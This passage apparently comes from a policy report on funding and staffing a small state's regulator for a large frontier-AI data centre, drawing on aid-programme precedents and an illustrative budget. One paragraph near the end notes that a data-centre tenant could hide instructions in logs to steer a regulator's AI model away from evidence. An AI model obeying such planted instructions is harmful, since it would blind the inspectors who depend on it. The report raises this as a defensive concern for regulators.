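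Advocates of exclusion rightly point out that members can withhold chips and cloud services even if they cannot stop models. Cutting off chips would immediately end the host government's hopes for a second data centre, but it would hurt the first more slowly because the 100,000 chips already there would keep working for years. Members could cut off cloud services within a day, but the project that worried them might not need any because it would be running on machines inside the country. Both measures would also need American participation.

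Listing is also slow. Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the grey list and Uganda four, after assessments that had taken more than a year. A tenant with the whole data centre could finish a very large training run in a month. An AI list could push a government to build an inspectorate over several years, but members would need a faster way to respond to a suspicious project, such as the power to order their own companies to stop dealing with one tenant.

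### Who else would pay

If cloud companies withdrew from the host state, a hospital that used a foreign model to read scans would lose it the same day, but the tenant training a frontier model would probably have prepared for the cut-off. FATF urges banks not to disrupt remittances and aid to listed countries, but it cannot make them take the risk. A chip company afraid of large fines might likewise refuse to sell to a university because checking the buyer would cost more than the sale was worth. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research linking grey-listing to cuts in development aid and in lending by international institutions, so penalizing a state for weak capacity can take away money it might have used to build that capacity.

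An AI regime could limit this harm by writing the exemptions into members' laws instead of advising companies to be careful. Members could stop large chip shipments and contracts for frontier training, but keep supplying ordinary software, medical tools and security updates. Companies that served exempt users in good faith would need protection from fines, or they would probably leave anyway.

Members could also restrict a single site instead of the whole country. In 2009 the EU let Garuda and three other Indonesian airlines return while it kept the rest banned, because those four could show they were safe. Similarly, an outside team might approve the host state's data centre before the national regulator met the full standard, if the inspectors stayed. The operator could keep its customers in the meantime, and the country would still need its own certificate before anyone connected a second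 data centre.

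## What capacity support would have to supply

To earn that certificate, the host state would need laws, people and equipment it lacks. Donors could cover the $8 million a year its government was short in the earlier example, but they would find it harder to supply inspectors who can read a training log and are willing to stay in a public job.

### What the seven tasks require

Lawyers would first have to write the duty to register, the licence conditions, the right of entry and the penalties, and fit them into existing law on property, trade secrets and search warrants. A foreign consultant can send a model text within a week, but local lawyers know better which clauses a judge would strike down. In 2003 Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries and found that legal institutions worked worse where a country had imported unfamiliar foreign law without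 adapting it. Which foreign system it had copied mattered less. They studied whole legal systems, so the result applies only loosely to a short AI statute, but it still gives donors a reason not to write the law themselves.

The regulator needs an income that a minister cannot cut in response to an unwelcome inspection. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, and the host state could charge its data centre a yearly levy per chip. The host state should probably also keep the work in one office. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, France plans to involve 14 separate bodies in enforcing the EU's AI Act, while Poland and Lithuania each chose one. If the host state divided its thirty officials among several ministries, they would spend much of their time coordinating with each other.

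Other institutes can test models for the host state, so it does not need its own laboratory. It needs a secure room and an encrypted connection, because developers will not send details of unreleased models through insecure channels. It also needs two or three officials with security clearance who are trained to understand the test results. Inspectors need similar training and their own instruments for measuring power use and network traffic, since operators could tamper with their own meters. Customs officers need serial numbers from the exporting country and a database showing which building each chip should be in. The courts need a judge who can issue warrants outside working hours.

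Staffing an incident contact at all hours takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an official works about 1,700 of them. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If the host state's only contact had not read the warning until the next morning, its ministries' websites would have stayed exposed overnight.

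A channel for tips costs much less. The European Commission has opened one for whistleblowers to report breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Nobody outside the host state's data centre can see what its tenants are doing, so a tip from one worried technician could be as useful as the work of several inspectors.

### What governments pay for this work

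Britain's AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The British science and technology ministry gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year until 2030 (DSIT 2025). The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so its 2025–26 budget is up to £660,000 for each of them, though the money also pays for grants and other employees. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, so the budget probably understates the cost of running it.

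In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. That £40 million is more than the host state would spend on all seven tasks in four years.

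The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but fewer specialists. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes the commissioner as saying that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models. The two figures may include different people, but both are far below the 160 by 2030 recommended in a proposal that Christoph cites. *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) blames slow hiring largely on the EU's rigid pay scales.

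Senior posts have been hard to fill too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had attracted some top researchers, including one from the British institute, but then had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has since appointed an Oxford professor as adviser. If an office with power over the world's leading developers has trouble hiring, the host state should expect more difficulty.

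Other governments spend much less. The British institute's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, according to Mint. Canada budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute. Singapore put 50 million Singapore dollars into a digital trust research centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. Kenya takes part in the same international network as these countries, but does not appear to have published a separate budget for the work.

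All these bodies mainly test models, do research or supervise developers. Their budgets are a reasonable guide to the cost of evaluation but a poor guide to the cost of inspecting data centres or tracking chips, since hardly any government has tried either on this scale.

### What earlier support programmes achieved

Rich countries have paid weaker ones to apply common rules before, in several ways.

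| Programme | How it works | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU twinning and expert missions | Officials from member states work inside a candidate's ministry for a year or more, or visit for a few days | Usually 1 to 2 million euros per twinning project | Many new laws and procedures, but less lasting change in how offices work |
| EU pre-accession aid | Grants for institutions, infrastructure and reform | About 14 billion euros for 2021 to 2027 | Mixed, and weak on courts and corruption |
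| Multilateral Fund | Pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals | $965 million for 2024 to 2026 | Nearly complete phase-out of the older chemicals |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | The United States pays to secure or destroy other countries' weapons | Around $400 million a year for much of its history | About 7,600 former Soviet strategic warheads deactivated by 2013 |
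| Pandemic Fund | Countries compete for grants to prepare for outbreaks | About $885 million in its first two rounds | Too early to tell whether countries detect outbreaks faster |

EU twinning looks well suited to a small regulator because it pairs a foreign official who has done the job with one who is learning it. The EU's Court of Auditors found in 2003 that twinning had helped candidate countries begin reforms. But projects often failed to leave behind an office that could apply EU law on its own, partly because their goals were too ambitious for the time available.

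The auditors were harsher about the EU's aid for courts in the Western Balkans, which came to about 700 million euros between 2014 and 2020. The European Parliament's *Report on the EU enlargement strategy* (2026) still cites their 2022 assessment, whose title includes the words "despite efforts, fundamental problems persist". The money made some courts more efficient but did little for their independence where politicians did not want it. An AI programme could likewise teach the host state's inspectors to read logs without making its ministers any more willing to act on the inspectors' findings.

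Skills can also disappear after donors leave. In 2009 Jan-Hinrik Meyer-Sahling found that the Baltic states had mostly continued their civil service reforms after joining the EU, while Poland and Slovakia had undone much of theirs. Donors had trained officials in both groups, so the outcome probably depended on whether governments kept the jobs secure and attractive.

A current example of donor help is more modest. Two consultants engaged by the German aid agency GIZ helped draft the *EU AI Act Readiness Assessment* (2026) for Kosovo's Office of the Prime Minister. It compares the country's position with the AI Act and sets out a sequence of actions, with a system for monitoring them. The host state could use such a plan, which would cost little, but it would be up to parliament to fund the actions.

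The Multilateral Fund has the best record of the five programmes at getting countries to comply. It pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the cost of giving up a chemical minus any savings. If a refrigerator factory needed $2 million of new equipment that would save it $500,000, the Fund would pay up to $1.5 million. It also finances a small ozone office in almost every developing country, with about $60,000 a year for the smallest. These offices collect the consumption figures that many countries could not compile in the treaty's first years. The Fund often paid larger grants in instalments. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories over a decade, and released the money year by year as auditors confirmed the cuts.

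The Fund does not pay for the share of a factory that belongs to owners from rich countries, and it pays less if the factory exports much of its output to such countries. The host state's data centre is run by a foreign company with mostly foreign customers, so the company would get almost nothing under these rules. That seems right, because it can afford to keep its own records. Donors should pay for the regulator that checks those records.

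Cooperative Threat Reduction is closer in purpose to capacity support for frontier AI, because the United States was paying to reduce a danger to itself. From 1991 the programme helped former Soviet states dismantle missiles, which were easy to count, and guard nuclear material. But it also spent nearly $100 million on a Russian plant for disposing of rocket fuel without making sure that the fuel would still be there, and learned in 2002 that Russia had already used it for space launches.

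Equipment did not guarantee security either. In 2001 American government auditors reported that new systems had made theft from Russian nuclear sites harder, but at one site they found a gate open and unattended. A study of donated and other medical equipment in poorer countries found that about 38 percent of it was out of service, mainly because of a lack of training, maintenance and reliable power. A donor that buys a network analyser for the host state's inspectors should therefore also pay for spare parts and for someone to use it.

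A related programme paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those with Western grants were less willing. The grants did not go to scientists at random, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, donors could pay the host state's inspectors a yearly supplement to stay, which would probably cost less than training a new group every two years.

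In the first round of the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, applicants from 133 countries asked for more than $2.5 billion, and the fund awarded $338 million. Competition lets donors choose good projects, but a ministry that cannot run a laboratory may also struggle to write a good grant application. A fund for inspecting large data centres would be safer if it paid every host country a basic amount and awarded only the rest by competition.

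Donors also need a way to decide which states lack capacity. In cybersecurity they often use maturity scores, which now influence hundreds of millions of dollars of aid, according to *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*. Assessors hold workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, then grade the country from "start-up" to "dynamic". The paper cites studies of Uganda that found more progress at the national level than in practice, and one of Peru, whose incident-response team had to rework the standard models substantially. It also cites a comparison of seven AI readiness indexes that found average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent. One index might therefore give the host state high priority for aid and another low priority. It would be more useful to ask the state's inspectors to examine one rack of servers and see how much of the inspection they could complete.

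### What support exists for AI

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund for AI in September 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions the next step, a report by the UN Secretary-General on voluntary ways of financing AI capacity. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a $3 billion target for such a fund, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Governments would decide whether to contribute and how much.

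The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has even less funding. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. The paper proposes that the Dialogue work towards a framework for AI capacity and access, with regional hubs, shared computing, data in many languages and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

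Most of this would help countries use AI rather than supervise it. The host state already has 100,000 chips on its territory. A UN fund that gave it more computing power would leave the data centre uninspected and might attract another one. Camelli and de Mooij propose a common framework for testing frontier models, which would help more directly but would not pay regulators' salaries. Supporters of an AI regime should ask for a separate budget line for regulators, because spending on computing power is more popular at home than spending on inspectors and would probably take up most of a shared fund.

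National testing institutes have done more practical work. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, with Kenya as the only African member. Its members have tested models together, including in Kiswahili, and compared their methods. The network has no power over developers and no duty to help outsiders, but the British institute publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, and the host state's officials could start using them now. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want capacity-building cooperation to make testing tools, standard methods and case studies available to more countries and keep them usable over time.

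Free tools are easier to share than people who can interpret the results. The Brussels Times reports that 60 independent experts now support the EU AI Office, which is still trying to hire more specialists of its own. The host state would often be trying to recruit the same specialists.

### What AI can do for a weak regulator

In June 2026 Politico reported that European Commission staff were using an in-house AI tool, GPT@EC, to check whether candidate countries' laws match EU law. Politico relied on two unnamed officials who work on enlargement, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este noua armă secretă a Uniunii Europene pentru extindere* and Mondo's *EU uključila vještačku inteligenciju u prijem novih članica*. Digi24 attributes a warning about the tool's mistakes to an official from a candidate country, but Mondo attributes it to a Commission official.

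The main claim is easy to believe. In 2025 the Commission compared more than 100,000 pages of Ukrainian law with EU law in under a year, according to NV's *EU completes audit of Ukrainian laws* (2025), and several other candidates want answers just as quickly. The Commission's latest annual report on simplification also describes digital tools that help staff find overlaps and contradictions between legal acts, mitk.am reports. Officials from two candidate countries told Politico that the tool should do only translation and simple tasks. Their caution makes sense because wrongly flagging a mismatch could delay a candidate by months. But current models are good at this kind of reading, and tired lawyers also make mistakes. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing how often its lawyers overrule the tool.

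Albania uses AI on the other side of the same negotiations. Its officials have used it to translate EU law and prepare tables that match each EU provision with an Albanian one, according to Scan TV's *EU integration is being accelerated by artificial intelligence*. According to the Albanian Government, Prime Minister Edi Rama said he had asked Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, whether AI could help Albania join the EU faster. If a government writes its tables with AI and the Commission checks them with AI, both tools may miss the same error.

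The Albanian Government has published such a table for its draft AI law, and one entry, whether a person or a program made it, may miss a difference in scope. The EU's AI Act applies to "affected persons" in the EU. The English version of the Albanian draft refers instead to "data subjects" in Albania, yet the table marks the provision "Fully compliant". In data protection law, a data subject is someone whose personal data an organisation processes. A delivery robot can injure a pedestrian without holding any data about them, so the Albanian wording could protect fewer people. The difference may only be a translation error, but a court might have to decide that years later.

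Critics in Albania worry more about control than speed. The Albanian Helsinki Committee and SCiDEV (2025) object that the government introduced AI for this legal work and other purposes without a clear legal basis. European Movement Albania's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026) finds significant gaps in the state's capacity to monitor and audit the systems it uses. College of Europe's *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe* warns that officials could lengthen the accession process by uncritically accepting a chatbot's assessment.

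The host state's regulator would gain more from AI agents than a well-staffed one would. An agent could draft regulations, sort incident reports overnight, compare customs papers with serial numbers and search months of logs for signs of a training run. The regulator might then need only one duty officer on call overnight instead of five. The Commission also offers public administrations a free tool in more than 30 languages for writing reports and tracking reporting duties (The Brussels Times, *EU launches free AI tool to streamline reporting across 30 languages*). An AI regime could give its members a similar tool for their registers of computing facilities.

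AI would help much less with detecting deliberate deception. If the operator handed over false logs, a model would process them faster than an official but might be no better at recognizing that they were false. A tenant could also hide instructions in the logs to steer the model away from the evidence. Somebody would still have to go into the building with an independent meter, and a minister would still have to decide whether to suspend the tenant.

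The regulator would also come to depend on a supplier. Most of the best models come from American companies, which the host state may have to investigate. The US government could also cut off access to them. Wealthy countries face the same problem. Britain is putting £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in model credits. The British government also tests those companies' models.

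The host state could reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own machines, kept outside the data centre because the operator might otherwise be able to watch the regulator at work. An open-weight model would be somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, but for searching logs, that would probably matter less than keeping the search secret. Members of the regime should also avoid all using the same tool, because doing so would carry the same risk as relying on a single shared test.

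### A budget for the host state

The budget below is illustrative, not an estimate for any real country. As before, enforcement costs $12 million a year at home or $5 million with a shared regional team, and the government can raise $4 million from general taxation.

The calculation assumes that an ordinary official costs $50,000 a year including overheads, a local inspector $60,000 and a specialist who could work abroad $250,000. The state itself would employ twenty such specialists. The regional body would have 45 specialists and a budget of $20 million, funded in equal shares by its ten members. The international service would have 200 specialists and a budget of $100 million. Rich members would pay half of this for their own protection, and fifty countries with large data centres would pay the other half in equal shares.

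| Yearly cost in $ million | All tasks at home | Shared regional body | International service and small national office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and licensing, 10 officials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incident contact | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Local inspectors, 10, 10 and 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Customs team and chip database | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prosecutors and courts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Premises, training and audit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
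| Twenty specialists | 5.0 | none | none |
| Secure rooms, computing and protection against theft | 3.5 | none | none |
| Replacing specialists who leave | 0.5 | none | none |
| Contribution to the shared body | none | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **5.0** | **3.0** |
| Shortfall after the state's own $4 million | 8.0 | 1.0 | none |

The table leaves out the cost of drafting the laws, which was the $3 million adoption cost in the earlier example. The last design is cheapest partly because the international service would staff the night desk and maintain the chip database for everyone.

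The ranking stays the same under some changes in the assumptions. If specialists cost $400,000 each, the totals would rise to $15 million, $5.7 million and $3.3 million. If five of the ten members left the regional body and it kept its full budget, the host state's total under that design would be $7 million. If rich members stopped paying their half of the international service, the state's bill would equal the $4 million it can raise.

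Enforcing everything at home looks even less practical when staffing is considered. If fifty countries each hired twenty specialists, they would need 1,000, perhaps ten times the technical staff of the British institute. The EU AI Office opened in 2024 and two years later had about forty people in its safety unit. Fifty poorer governments hiring at the same time seem unlikely to do better. Their laboratories would also be poorly funded. The $9 million that the host state would spend on specialists and equipment is about a tenth of the British institute's budget, at $1.33 to the pound, so its staff would mostly read other institutes' results anyway.

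Money is a less serious obstacle than the earlier example suggested. A levy of $80 per chip would raise $8 million, enough to close the gap even in the most expensive design. That is less than half a percent of the $1.75 billion the data centre could earn in a year. The operator would object, and might build the second data centre in a neighbouring country that had no levy. The members could prevent such a move by writing the same levy into the treaty for every large site.

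Fees from data centres should go into a common fund that pays each regulator a fixed amount. A regulator funded by the fees of a single data centre would lose all its income by closing it. With a common fund, the host state's inspectors could recommend closure and still expect to be paid.

Under the international design, the state would have $1 million of its own money left over, some of which should probably go into pay. Half a million dollars would raise spending on each of the five local inspectors from $60,000 to $160,000, which might be enough to keep them from leaving for jobs at the data centre. Their colleagues in telecom licensing would be unhappy about the increase.
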